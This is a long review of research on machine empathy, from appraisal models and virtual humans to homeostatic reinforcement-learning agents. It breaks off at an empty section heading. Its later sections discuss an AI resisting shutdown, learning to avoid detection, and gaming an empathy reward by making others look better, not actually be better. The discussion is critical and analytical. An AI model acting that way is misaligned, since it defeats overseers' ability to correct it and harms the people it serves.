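Appraisal means judging an event against someone's goals and attachments. Many designers have used the appraisal model that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), known as OCC. In OCC, every emotion is a reaction to an event, an action or an object. People are pleased or displeased about events depending on their goals, and they approve or disapprove of actions depending on their standards. Some emotions combine these reactions. Gratitude, for example, means approving of what someone did and being pleased about the result.

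In OCC, empathy belongs to the fortunes-of-others emotions, which depend on whether an event is good or bad for another person and whether the observer is pleased about it. An observer who is displeased about someone's misfortune feels sorry for them, and one who is pleased gloats. Good fortune can make an observer happy for the other person or resentful. *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017) explains that the strength of the observer's emotion depends partly on OCC's "desirability-for-other" variable, which represents how good or bad the event is for the other person.

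To apply OCC to the dog owner, a designer would have to list what the owner cares about. Suppose the designer gives the dog's company a weight of 0.9 and the dog's freedom from pain a weight of 0.5. The death takes away the dog's company, so the death's desirability for the owner is −0.9. If the dog had been in pain for months, its death would also fulfil the second goal, and the model could predict relief alongside the sadness. A system that only matched expressions would miss the relief unless it showed on the owner's face.

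"Sorry-for" is only the name of a variable in the machine, and its value depends on other variables, such as how much the machine likes the owner and whether the owner deserved the misfortune. OCC doesn't specify a formula for combining them, so designers choose their own. A simple one would multiply the severity of the event (0.9) by liking (0.7), which gives 0.63, and subtract a threshold of 0.2, below which no emotion occurs. The value of "sorry-for" would then be 0.43, which the expression module might turn into a moderately sad face.

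Designers also have to choose whose goals a machine uses to judge a situation. Rodrigues and colleagues built simulated characters that imagined themselves in another character's situation and appraised it by their own goals. The better this appraisal fitted the emotion on the other character's face, the stronger the empathic response. Yalçın and DiPaola object that this design leaves out theory of mind, the ability to attribute separate beliefs and wishes to others. If someone's dog died, a character with no goals concerning dogs would see nothing bad in the death, and the mismatch with the owner's grief would weaken its response. A machine could avoid this by storing the owner's goals separately from its own, which would be a simple software version of the self-other distinction.

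### How much of an emotion to share

De Vignemont and Singer write that people would be in "permanent emotional turmoil" if they fully shared every emotion they noticed. Designers therefore need a rule for how strongly a machine should respond to a particular person.

*Empathy and its Modulation in a Virtual Human* (2013), by Boukricha, Wachsmuth and colleagues at Bielefeld University, describes a virtual woman called EMMA. Her software represents each emotion as a point in a space with three dimensions: pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). To match facial expressions to points, the researchers had 353 people rate 3,517 randomly generated expressions of EMMA's face. When the software detects an expression on someone else, it works out which of EMMA's own facial movements would produce that expression and looks up the corresponding point. It thus interprets other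 faces by means of EMMA's own, much as the perception-action model suggests people do.

An empathic emotion arises only if the other's state is strong enough or changes suddenly. The software then calculates how much of it EMMA shares:

$$e_{\text{shared}} = o + m\,(e - o)$$

Here $e$ is the emotion EMMA perceives, $o$ is EMMA's own mood, and $m$ is a weighted average of liking and familiarity, each between 0 and 1. EMMA's mood stays the same when $m$ is 0 and matches the perceived emotion when $m$ is 1.

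On the pleasure dimension alone, which runs from −1 to 1, the dog owner is at −0.8 and EMMA, in a fairly good mood, is at 0.4. If EMMA's liking for the owner is 0.8 and its familiarity with them is 0.4, and both count equally, then $m$ is 0.6. The shared emotion is 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.8 − 0.4) = −0.32, and EMMA looks mildly sad. For an equally sad stranger, with EMMA's liking at 0.2 and familiarity at 0, $m$ is only 0.1 and the shared emotion is 0.28, so EMMA would still be cheerful.

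Each emotion has a surrounding region, and the software suppresses any shared emotion that falls outside it, so that EMMA doesn't display something incompatible with the other's situation. Inside the region, it calculates a degree of empathy:

$$\text{degree} = \left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2$$

$d$ is the distance between the shared emotion and the perceived one, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance the region allows. If $d_{\max}$ is 0.8, the familiar owner's distance of 0.48 gives a degree of 0.16. The stranger's distance of 1.08 exceeds $d_{\max}$, so the degree is 0 and EMMA's good mood continues. A higher degree also makes the shared emotion fade more slowly.

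These equations build in the human bias towards people one likes, but a designer can remove it by setting $m$ to the same value for everyone. They also rule out gloating, since liking can't be negative. A more serious weakness is that EMMA reads emotions only from faces, so the owner's brave smile could make it underestimate their grief. The degree of empathy measures only how similar the two emotions are, so the friend who burst into tears would score higher than the one who calmly offered to come round after work.

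### How observers judged EMMA and M-Path

In EMMA's evaluation, thirty people watched videos of conversations between EMMA, a human called Lisa and another virtual character, MAX. Lisa complimented EMMA and then insulted MAX. EMMA always answered with a reproach such as "You are nasty to MAX", but the researchers set EMMA's liking for MAX to 0, 0.5 or 1, which changed its facial expression and tone of voice. On a scale from −3 (very cold to MAX) to 3 (feeling with MAX), viewers rated EMMA 0.46, 0.99 and 1.61 on average, in order of increasing liking. They also thought EMMA had a better relationship with MAX when the liking value was higher.

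This is good evidence that people can recognise degrees of empathy from face and voice alone. Viewers gave EMMA a slightly positive rating even when liking was set to 0 and it kept its happy expression, perhaps because the reproach defended MAX. However, EMMA was empathising with another program, and the experiment varied only liking, so it didn't test the effect of familiarity or mood.

The tests of M-Path used a similar method. Yalçın and DiPaola recruited people online to watch recordings in which an actor told the character emotional stories. The viewers rated M-Path's empathy on a questionnaire scored from −32 to 32. The table gives the average scores.

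| What M-Path did | Viewers | Nodding only | Mimicry | Affect matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to a simple story | 36 | −5.5 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Listened and replied to a simple story | 24 | not tested | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Listened and replied to a story with several emotions | 24 | not tested | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Mimicry and affect matching were both clearly better than nodding, but the difference between them was statistically significant only for the stories with several emotions. In one, an actor talking about a new pet dog went from excitement through disgust and worry to happiness. The mimicking character kept the expression it had copied and gave a generic reply, which some viewers found confused or indifferent. Similarly, if a bereaved owner ended a sad account by laughing at a funny memory of the dog, a mimicking character would keep smiling.

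Lim and Yalçin summarise this work as showing that facial expressions are enough for affective empathy and that words add little. The results support this for simple stories. With the more complex ones, the two versions of M-Path differed in both their words and their facial expressions during the reply, so either could explain the better rating. The viewers were also judging how M-Path treated someone else, and a person who had just lost a dog might judge it differently.

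### Does the emotion have to fit?

Users rated several other systems more highly than unemotional versions. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, one of the first characters to process video, voice and speech in real time, responded with facial expressions and spoken feedback. According to Lim and Yalçin, users found it more engaging and appropriate than a version with an expressionless face and voice. Christine Lisetti and colleagues built a virtual counsellor that encouraged people to change unhealthy habits and adapted its words and expressions to theirs. In a controlled study, participants strongly preferred it to a neutral character and to a text-based program, and rated it better for motivation, enjoyment and safety.

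These comparisons can't show whether people respond to empathy or just to liveliness, because a blank face is unpleasant to talk to. Magalie Ochs and colleagues controlled for this by comparing an empathic character with an unemotional one and with one that expressed the opposite kind of emotion, such as happiness when the user had reason to be annoyed. Boukricha and colleagues report that people judged the empathic character more positively and the mismatched one more negatively, so expressing just any emotion isn't enough.

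An emotion can match the user's and still be wrong for the situation. In Christian Becker-Asano's study of MAX as a card-game opponent, users found it strange that MAX cheered when they won, since a competitor normally wants to win. In OCC's terms, the rule of sharing the player's joy ignored MAX's own goals in the game. Boukricha and colleagues also cite evidence from the game that empathic emotions can increase players' arousal and cause stress. But an unemotional MAX irritated users most, and a calming gesture from MAX reduced their negative emotions when they were frustrated.

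### How people react to robots

Robots add a physical presence. *Towards more humane machines*, a 2018 chapter by Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues, describes EMOTE, a European project that built an empathic robot tutor to teach children map-reading and sustainability. Children looked at the robot when it greeted or questioned them, and they often smiled when it praised them. In a short comparison, they saw the empathic robot as a friend and a version without empathy as a tutor. But over two months with the empathic robot, most came to see it as a classmate.

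People who see a robot as a friend don't necessarily learn more from it. Paiva and colleagues do cite an experiment in which a more socially supportive robot tutor improved children's learning. But the robot was also more communicative and better at directing attention, so empathy may have contributed little to the improvement.

Iolanda Leite and colleagues (2014) studied a longer relationship between children and iCat, a cat-like robot that played chess with them at an elementary school. iCat estimated from a child's nonverbal behaviour whether they were feeling good or bad, then chose a kind of support, such as information, practical help or encouragement. According to Lim and Yalçin, the empathic behaviour could make interactions last longer, and it improved the children's engagement and their sense that the robot was present and helping them. These results matter more than ratings of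 short videos because the children interacted with the robot themselves and had time to get bored with it.

*Why Can't We Be Friends?* describes another chess experiment, in which 40 participants played against each other in pairs. The robot behaved empathically towards one player in each pair and neutrally towards the other. This design rules out the possibility that people just like a particular robot or game. In their survey, Paiva and colleagues cite related research by Leite's group in which people saw robots that behaved empathically as friendlier.

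But people don't always want to hear about a robot's feelings. Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues describe an experiment with Emys, a robot that played a game against people and used OCC to work out its emotions. After each round, one version summarised how it had felt, for example that it "wanted to win the game which made me feel frightened". The researchers had expected people to see this version as more human-like, but found no significant difference in how people perceived the robot.

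Part of people's response may come from their own empathy for the robot. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a 2025 review, gives the example of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot whose destruction upset people around the world. The review treats people's feelings for robots separately from their reactions to robots that seem to empathise with them. Experiments often mix the two. A child who likes iCat may feel understood by it or may just find it sweet. An experimenter could separate these effects by comparing a robot that comforts the child with an equally endearing one that needs comforting. The review also raises the possibility that interacting with robots could strengthen people's empathy for one another.

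### Why these systems stayed in scripted settings

M-Path's conference demonstration shows how narrow such systems were. The character interviewed visitors to classify their personalities, and another program then painted their portraits in a fitting style. It asked five questions, such as "Do you normally talk and interact with a lot of people?", and only had to work out whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative. Yalçin and colleagues report that it recognised about 85% of the speech correctly and interpreted about 83% of that correctly, so roughly three in ten answers were misheard or misinterpreted.

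After each answer, M-Path responded with an emotional reaction and a short comment, then asked the next question. If a visitor had said their dog had just died, it might have expressed sympathy and then asked whether they normally talk to a lot of people.

Games suit appraisal better, because a program can calculate how each event affects the players. Emys used a standard game-playing algorithm to work out how good or bad a move was for it, then used OCC to turn the result into an emotion. In a blackjack game by Brave and colleagues, the character responded only to how the game was going for the player, without detecting the player's emotions. People still found it more likeable, trustworthy and caring than a character without empathy.

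No algorithm of that kind can calculate what a dog's death means to its owner. Designers would have to anticipate that people love their dogs, that fourteen years together is a long time, and that the owner may feel guilty about having waited too long to call the vet. They would also need a suitable reply for each case. They could do this for a card game or a counselling session with a fixed agenda, but in open conversation people bring up far more than anyone can list.

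Yalçın and DiPaola point out that psychological theories of empathy are often too vague to translate directly into a program, especially where they involve theory of mind. Two teams can therefore build quite different systems from the same theory. This weakens one of the main arguments for designed models, that researchers can use them to test the theories behind them. If a system fails, the theory may be wrong, or the engineers may have filled its gaps badly.

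Even so, designed systems allow control that is hard to get any other way. Boukricha's team could change EMMA's liking for MAX while keeping its words and mood constant, and see what people noticed. Engineers can also test each part separately. If M-Path cheerfully congratulates the dog owner, they can check whether the camera misread the brave smile, the controller chose the wrong signal or someone put the wrong sentence on the list. If EMMA is too cold towards strangers, they know which number to raise.

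### Putting language models into robots

Researchers began using data to teach machines empathic replies before today's chatbots. Rashkin and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 conversations in which a listener responds to someone's emotional experience, and trained a dialogue model on them. People judged that its replies showed more understanding of the speaker's feelings. Today's language models don't need a list of likely topics, so a robot that uses one could respond to the dog owner's guilt about the vet even if no one had planned for it.

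The robot still has to use its face and voice at the right moment. Lim and Yalçin call this a significant challenge, especially for robots, because of processing delays, limited hardware and the difficulty of getting all the parts to work together. To answer the dog owner, a robot has to detect that they have finished speaking, turn the speech into text, generate a reply, turn the reply into speech and move its face in time with it. A two-second pause hardly matters in a text chat, but a robot whose face stays still that long after hearing "My dog died this morning" could look indifferent.

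Designed systems already contain a partial solution. M-Path's face responds while the user is talking, and in the affect-matching version it then shows an expression that fits the story until a sentence is ready. A robot could similarly use a fast controller for nods and expressions and a slower language model for words. The two would have to share information, or the controller might mirror the owner's brave smile while the language model offers condolences. Engineers would also control only part of the response, because the language model has no explicitly programmed "liking" variable for them to adjust, as EMMA does.

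Researchers are beginning to study words and body language together. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) studies AI characters in virtual reality that attune their words to the user's and mimic the user's behaviour. It notes that earlier studies of mimicry mostly involved short interactions or scripted tasks, or tested mimicry apart from natural conversation. In one of these studies, Bailenson and Yee found that people rated a virtual character more positively and found it more persuasive when it subtly copied their head movements. If this effect carries over to long, unscripted conversations, a robot that mirrors a grieving person well could be better at both comforting them and talking them into things.

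## Could a machine develop empathy from needs of its own?

EMMA could look sad about an insult to MAX, but nothing that happened to MAX affected how well EMMA was doing. Some researchers want to give a machine needs of its own, such as energy or an undamaged body, and let it learn to respond to others from what happens when those needs go unmet. Roboticists such as Minoru Asada hope empathy acquired this way would carry over to situations nobody planned for. Damasio and his colleagues also think it would make machines less dangerous.

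### Learning empathy from a caregiver

Doctors can usually recognize a patient's distress and still operate calmly. When the patient is their own child, the distress affects them directly, and many find it hard to operate at all. In *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012) use this comparison to separate two goals for robots, recognizing someone's distress and being affected by it. They call the first empathy and the second sympathy, though most psychologists would call them cognitive and affective empathy. They think robots with hand-written rules can manage only the first. For the second, they want engineers to specify as little as possible and let the robot learn the rest through its body and by interacting with people.

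Asada explains in *Affective Developmental Robotics* that the order of learning comes from child development. Infants hit things and reach for them, and their movements fall into rhythm with whatever they touch. At this age they don't distinguish themselves from their surroundings. When they see someone move, they tend to make the same movement, which researchers call motor mimicry. Asada suggests that making the movement brings on the emotion that goes with it, which produces emotional contagion.

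Turn-taking then teaches infants that other people are separate from them. When a caregiver and child roll a ball back and forth, they still share a rhythm, but one acts while the other waits. The child has to hold back at the right moment and notice that some of the movements are not its own. A child who can do this can also begin to attribute a shared emotion to the other person, which turns emotional contagion into affective empathy. Cognitive empathy develops as the child learns that other people see things from a different position.

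Asada describes sympathy as synchrony that the observer inhibits. A sympathetic person recognises someone's sadness and understands its cause, but responds with a different emotion, such as concern. Asada compares this to recognising that music is sad but enjoying it. The same control over one's emotions makes envy and schadenfreude possible, so a robot that completed this development wouldn't necessarily be kind.

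Researchers have built parts of the sequence. Nagai and colleagues gave a robot blurred vision that gradually sharpened. At first it couldn't tell its own actions from a person's, so it linked both to the same motor commands. Later it could tell them apart but kept the links, which let it imitate people. Watanabe and colleagues built a robot that learned from a caregiver who mirrored or exaggerated its facial expressions, as parents do with babies. The robot linked each of the caregiver's expressions to its own internal state at the time. Afterwards, seeing one of those expressions evoked the matching state. But Asada admits that no computational model covers the whole sequence yet. Watanabe's team also took the robot's internal states from psychological studies of emotion, not from anything the robot needed.

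### A robot with an insula

In 2015, Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built a robot whose states depended on its needs. Lim and Yalçin explain the idea by comparing the robot to a newborn, who cries when hunger, cold or a wet nappy threatens its physical balance. For a robot, a low battery could correspond to hunger, and overheated motors to being too hot.

Robot vacuum cleaners return to their charging stations when the battery runs low, but nobody thinks they feel bad. Lim wanted to know what was missing, and she based her answer on the insula, the brain region that also appeared in the studies of empathy for pain. Some neuroscientists believe it interprets signals from the body as good or bad. In a simple robot, a low battery turns on a red light directly. In Lim's design, the low battery first puts a central hub, the artificial insula, into a bad state, which turns on the light. Getting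 stuck under a sofa could put the hub into the same state and turn on the same light. The bad state could also make the robot move more slowly to save energy, much as a tired dog lies down.

Caregivers then trained the robot by speaking to it in tones that Kismet could recognise, such as praise and comfort. Lim considers this history essential. She compares a robot with pre-programmed feelings to a theme-park castle, which may have the right towers but would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it with the old techniques.

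The hub is still only a variable, and routing signals through it doesn't show that the robot feels anything. But because the hub gives the robot one bad state for many kinds of trouble, the robot can learn to connect that state with other people's voices and faces, which it couldn't do if it had a separate rule for each problem. Lim and Yalçin describe the robot as a basic version and think that fuller emotional development would take much more learning.

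### The argument for vulnerable machines

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals these are. An AI system normally gets its goals from its designers, while living things have a goal of their own, which is to stay alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities such as temperature within the range they need to survive. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well this is going.

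They propose machines that regulate themselves in a similar way. Soft robotics could supply suitable bodies, since engineers can now make stretchable electronic skin that detects where it is damaged. The machine would also have to combine its senses into one assessment of its situation, for example by learning which lip movements go with which sounds. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes their expectation that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered" by a robot concerned with its own survival. This might make robots more adaptable, but their designers wouldn't choose the values.

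A machine that looks after itself has no reason yet to look after anyone else. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include both Man and Damasio, make that connection in their 2023 paper. Together with the explanations that members of the group gave Crable, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers can't foresee every decision that a flexible AI will face, so they can't write a rule for each one.
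2. Threatening the AI with shutdown won't fill the gap, because it may just learn to avoid detection.
3. Teaching it to recognise emotions and perform sympathy won't either, because human sociopaths can do both and still harm people.
4. What restrains most people is that harm to others affects them as if it were happening to themselves.
5. Harm can only affect a system in this way if the system can itself come to harm.
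6. So a safe AI needs artificial vulnerability, along with a link between its own condition and other people's.

The first premise is plausible. The third is too weak to support the group's claim that current approaches promote sociopathic behaviour, because the ability to read emotions doesn't determine what a machine does with them. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that asks people questions to reduce its uncertainty about their minds, and notes that the agent could use the answers to cooperate or compete, depending on its objectives. A machine with a helpful objective may not need affect at all. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) presents a model from Yi Zeng's group in Beijing that uses only cognitive empathy and helps other agents avoid danger.

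Damasio's group could answer with the first premise, that an objective written by designers will fail in situations they didn't foresee. But designers also write the link in the last step, which is easier to see in the mathematics.

### The mathematics of a shared need

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a form of it in which reward depends on the agent's own body. The agent has an internal quantity $s$, such as its energy, and a set point $s^*$, the value it needs. Its drive $D$ measures how far it is from the set point, for example as the squared distance:

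$$D = (s - s^*)^2$$

The reward at each step is the fall in drive, multiplied by a positive constant $\beta$ that only sets the scale:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Eating when hungry brings the agent closer to its set point and earns a positive reward. Going without food earns a negative one. To make the agent respond to a partner's needs as well, designers can add the partner's drive to its own, with a weight $w$:

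$$D = D_{\text{own}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose both agents have a set point of 1. The first has 0.8 units of energy, its partner has 0.3, and the first can hand over 0.1. The first agent's own drive is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its partner's is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive, the first agent's total drive is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.285. After the transfer, the agents have 0.7 and 0.4, and the total falls to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.27, so the first agent is rewarded for sharing. With a weight of 0, only its own drive counts, and sharing would raise that from 0.04 to 0.09, so the agent learns to keep its energy.

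The transfer raises the first agent's drive by 0.05 and lowers its partner's by 0.13, so sharing reduces the weighted total whenever the weight is above about 0.38. Because the drive is squared, the same 0.1 units matter more to an agent that is nearly empty than to one that is nearly full, which also limits how much the first agent gives. With a weight of 0.5, a second transfer would bring the total back up to 0.285, so the agent does best to stop at 0.7 units while its partner still has only 0.4. With a weight of 1, it would do best to share until both had 0.55. In effect, the weight, which somebody has to choose, sets how much inequality the agent will accept.

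### What coupled agents learned

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested the idea in a simulation modelled on capuchin monkeys, which will share food with a neighbour through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food that the other, the Partner, can't reach. The Possessor can only eat the food or pass it to the Partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the run ends.

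If the Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy, passing never pays, because eating keeps its energy high and passing risks a drop. Yoshida and Man compared this baseline with three kinds of empathy and ran each condition 20 times:

- In the cognitive condition, the Possessor could also observe the Partner's energy.
- In the affective condition, it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's with a weight of 0.5.
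- In the full condition, it had both the observation and the coupling.

The baseline and cognitive agents rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short. Affective agents passed it often, whether or not the Partner needed it, and kept both agents going. Agents in the full condition learned to pass food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

Two harder worlds gave similar results. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents could move around a field, but an agent that ran too low on energy or had a rare accident couldn't move until its partner brought food. Yoshida and Man show an affective agent collecting a food pellet, returning to its immobile partner and feeding it until it can move again.

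Yoshida and Man acknowledged that these experiments were unrealistic because the simulation gave the Possessor its partner's exact energy or built that energy into the reward. Animals have to infer such things from how others look and behave. In 2025, they therefore gave each agent a visible "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expressions, and then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. The table shows the average number of steps the agents survived in the row of squares, with a trained decoder and with one that had random settings.

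| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Decoded energy of the Partner, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Coupling made a large difference. The advantage of combining it with observation is less certain because the results varied a lot between runs. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected coupling through an untrained decoder to help, and they can't yet fully explain why it did.

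The cognitive agents' failure to help is weak evidence for the vulnerability argument. Their reward did not depend on the Partner's welfare, so they had no reason to help, whatever they observed. A better test of vulnerability would have included an agent whose reward depended *only* on the Partner's energy. If that agent had also learned to help, perhaps eating just enough to carry on, then the coupling between its reward and the Partner's energy would explain the helping, and the agent's own needs would matter only as a means to it.

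The affective agents may also not have shared the Partner's distress while they acted. That distress was part of the reward used to train their network, but in the original experiments a trained affective agent had no input that changed as the Partner starved. It passed food because doing so had earned reward in the past. The full condition is closer to empathy because the Partner's current state affects what the agent does.

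Researchers can also study such agents by looking inside their networks. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines a network with two layers of 17 artificial neurons that controlled an agent able to help a partner called Toad. One neuron on the path to the "help" action received input both from neurons that processed Toad's distress like the agent's own and from neurons that distinguished the two. This resembles affective empathy with a self-other distinction only in how the neurons are connected.

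### Agents that learned from pain

Zeng's group has also built models in which an agent has to experience pain before it can recognise pain in others. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) uses a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as those in the brain do. The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each step will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, the damage disrupts its movements, so a command to go right may take it left. The model defines pain as the squared error between the predicted and actual positions. Like the drive in Yoshida and Man's agents, this measures how far the body is from where it should be.

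Pain turns the agent red. The agent perceives its own colour 200 milliseconds after its motor neurons start to fire, while they are still active, and this overlap strengthens the connections between perceiving red and producing it. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another agent that is red activates the agent's own pain neurons. The network also develops neurons that fire when the agent expresses pain itself but not when it sees another agent do so. These neurons allow it to tell whose pain it is, and it doesn't turn red when it sees another agent in pain.

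The group then put this agent in a safe area and a second agent in a danger zone. When the second agent got hurt and turned red, the first agent's pain neurons fired too. Through reinforcement learning, the first agent found that touching a switch opened a passage to safety. The second agent escaped and turned green, which ended the pain of both. Feng and colleagues based the task on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

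The rescuer in that task had nothing else to do. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave it a goal of its own, worth a reward of 10, and subtracted 1 for every step. They also varied its level of empathy by inhibiting some of its pain neurons. At 95%, the trained agent rescued its companion in all ten episodes. At 70% it did so in five to nine, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. Agents with moderate empathy mostly helped when the switch was nearby, while the most empathetic would turn back to help just before reaching their own goal.

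Zhao and colleagues note that more empathic people also give more weight to others' interests. But they had added the empathic reward to the reward for the job and amplified it, following a principle they chose in advance: "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." An agent with a bigger reward for helping will help more, so the correlation mostly shows that the model works as designed, not that pain neurons by themselves lead to moral priorities. The experiment does show a trade-off between helping and doing the job, since shared pain below a certain level didn't change behaviour because the reward for the job was larger.

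### From shared distress to concern

These worlds leave out most of what makes helping difficult. The agents have the same kind of body, the same needs and the same way of expressing them, so an agent can reliably use its own experience to understand another's. Distress has one cause and one remedy, and no agent hides it or fakes it. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents use the same function to turn energy into expressions. A robot and a person share no such function, so the robot would have to learn from caregivers what human expressions mean, as Asada proposes.

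In an open world, a fixed weight would also leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that always gives half weight to its partner's needs would keep feeding a partner that had stopped looking for food. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead propose agents that give each other gifts and adjust how much they give to the social relationships they have learned. This protects the agents from exploitation, but it could bring back the favouritism of human empathy.

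Another problem is that an agent can reduce shared distress without helping anyone. In Batson's experiment, participants who felt mainly personal distress tended to leave when leaving was easy. Yoshida and Man's agents can't leave, and they can't ignore the Partner's drive, because the program calculates it for them. If the Possessor could switch off its decoder, doing so might be easier than carrying food across the grid, but it wouldn't show concern for the Partner.

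Zhao's agents have a similar weakness, because their relief depends on the other agent's colour. An agent could end its own pain by painting its injured companion green. The equivalent in a real robot would be making people look better instead of feel better. Proponents could fairly answer that human empathy has the same weakness, and that an agent with a good model of others would know that paint doesn't heal. But that knowledge only helps if the agent's reward depends on the other's actual condition, which it can never observe directly.

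### Should anyone build a machine that can suffer?

Lim and Yalçin ask whether the benefits could justify inflicting pain on a robot. Reinforcement learning makes their question harder, because agents learn to avoid distress partly by becoming distressed. Yoshida and Man trained the agents in their field for 20 million steps. If low energy hurt, this training would have involved a great deal of pain, and engineers would repeat it for every new version.

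There is little reason to think that it hurts. An agent's energy is a single number, and a thermostat also measures its distance from a set point. But Man and Damasio want to build machines with "equivalents to feeling" that could serve as a platform for investigating consciousness. Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* describes the disagreement about whether they could succeed. Damasio and others consider a body necessary for consciousness, while other theorists think sophisticated information processing would be enough. If those theorists are right, even a simulated agent might suffer once it was complex enough.

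Cooperman, in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, quotes Damasio as saying that artificial minds have no life to worry about and "have nothing to lose." He concedes that a machine might develop some sense of itself, but thinks it wouldn't be a consciousness like ours. This may reassure people about today's systems, but less so about machines that engineers would build specifically to have something to lose.

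The vulnerability argument therefore faces a dilemma. If a number in a reward function is enough to restrain a machine, the machine doesn't need feelings, and designers might get the same restraint from a well-chosen objective. If only felt pain is enough, making AI safe for people requires creating beings that can suffer. Damasio's group could reply that its machines would have nonconscious states that matter to them and guide them in unforeseen situations. That is possible, but no experiment has shown that such states would restrain a machine better than an ordinary objective.

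Self-preservation is the more practical danger. A machine that has to keep itself intact has a reason to resist being turned off. A robot that gives a person's shortfalls a weight of 0.5 also counts its own twice as heavily.

According to ScienceAlert, Man and Damasio say that robots that get better at feeling will also get better at empathy, and that this should keep them from turning against people. The simulations give little support to the first claim. The baseline agents learned to meet their own needs but let their partners starve. They began to help only when Yoshida and Man added the coupling term. Even then, a machine might protect itself first if the coupling weight were too low.

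The group's argument against shutdown threats also counts against its proposal. If a machine that faces shutdown may learn to avoid detection, a machine with a built-in drive to survive has more reason to do so. Designers could compromise by having the machine use its own states to interpret people's states but receive reward based only on theirs. It would look after itself only as much as it needed to in order to help them. This might be safer, but the machine would not have the independent goal of staying intact that Man and Damasio started with.

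### What such a robot could do for the dog owner

Imagine a robot that combines these ideas. Caregivers have taught it what sad voices mean, it has an artificial insula, and its drive includes the drives of the people around it. Its owner tells it, "My dog died this morning after fourteen years together." The owner's voice puts the robot's hub into a bad state. The robot checks its battery and motors, finds nothing wrong, and attributes the distress to the owner. It now has a reason to act, unlike M-Path, whose sad expression affects nothing else.

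Choosing what to do is harder here than in the simulations, where a food pellet or an open passage solves the problem, because no action will bring back the dog. A robot that earned reward whenever the owner looked less sad might change the subject, tell jokes or suggest visiting a breeder that day. If it sat quietly and let the owner talk about the dog, the owner might cry harder, and the robot would get a negative reward. Reinforcement learning can in principle favour actions that increase distress now but bring relief later. But to learn that listening has this effect in grief, the robot would need experience of many bereavements, or some other source of knowledge about them. It would also need a set point for mourning, and it is unclear what that should be, since few people would want to stop grieving for their dog on the day it died.

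The robot's own history wouldn't help much either. It has run low on power, but a charging station has always solved the problem, and it has never been attached to anyone. People who have never felt pain can still respond to it in others, so the robot may not need to have lost a dog to respond to someone who has. But an experience closer to that loss than a flat battery would probably help, such as depending on one caregiver for years and then having to do without her. To give a robot that experience, its makers would have to let it become attached to her and then take her away.

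## What happens inside a language model when it replies with empathy?

A language model's training text includes a great many accounts of grief, so the model can learn, without experiencing bereavement, that letting someone cry can help. Researchers can examine how the model uses this knowledge more closely than they can examine a brain, because they can record every number the model computes and change any of them while it is writing a sentence.

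### From predicting characters to playing one

A model predicts text better if it keeps track of what the people in the text feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example of customers, who write differently when they are angry. A model that detects anger in the first line of a complaint can better predict the rest, so it can learn to detect anger without anyone labelling it.

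Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regards an AI assistant as another character that the model writes. When the developers' further training doesn't cover a situation, the model may rely on what it has learned about how people behave, including how they react emotionally.

Rashkin and colleagues had taken a more direct approach with EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations they published in 2019. Crowdworkers wrote the conversations, each about a situation matched to one of 32 emotions. In one, an angry speaker says that a goose has stolen the toupee they needed to impress a new secretary. General assistants learn what a sympathetic listener tends to say as a by-product of learning to predict far more text. Researchers now also use EmpatheticDialogues to test these assistants.

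### A direction for each emotion

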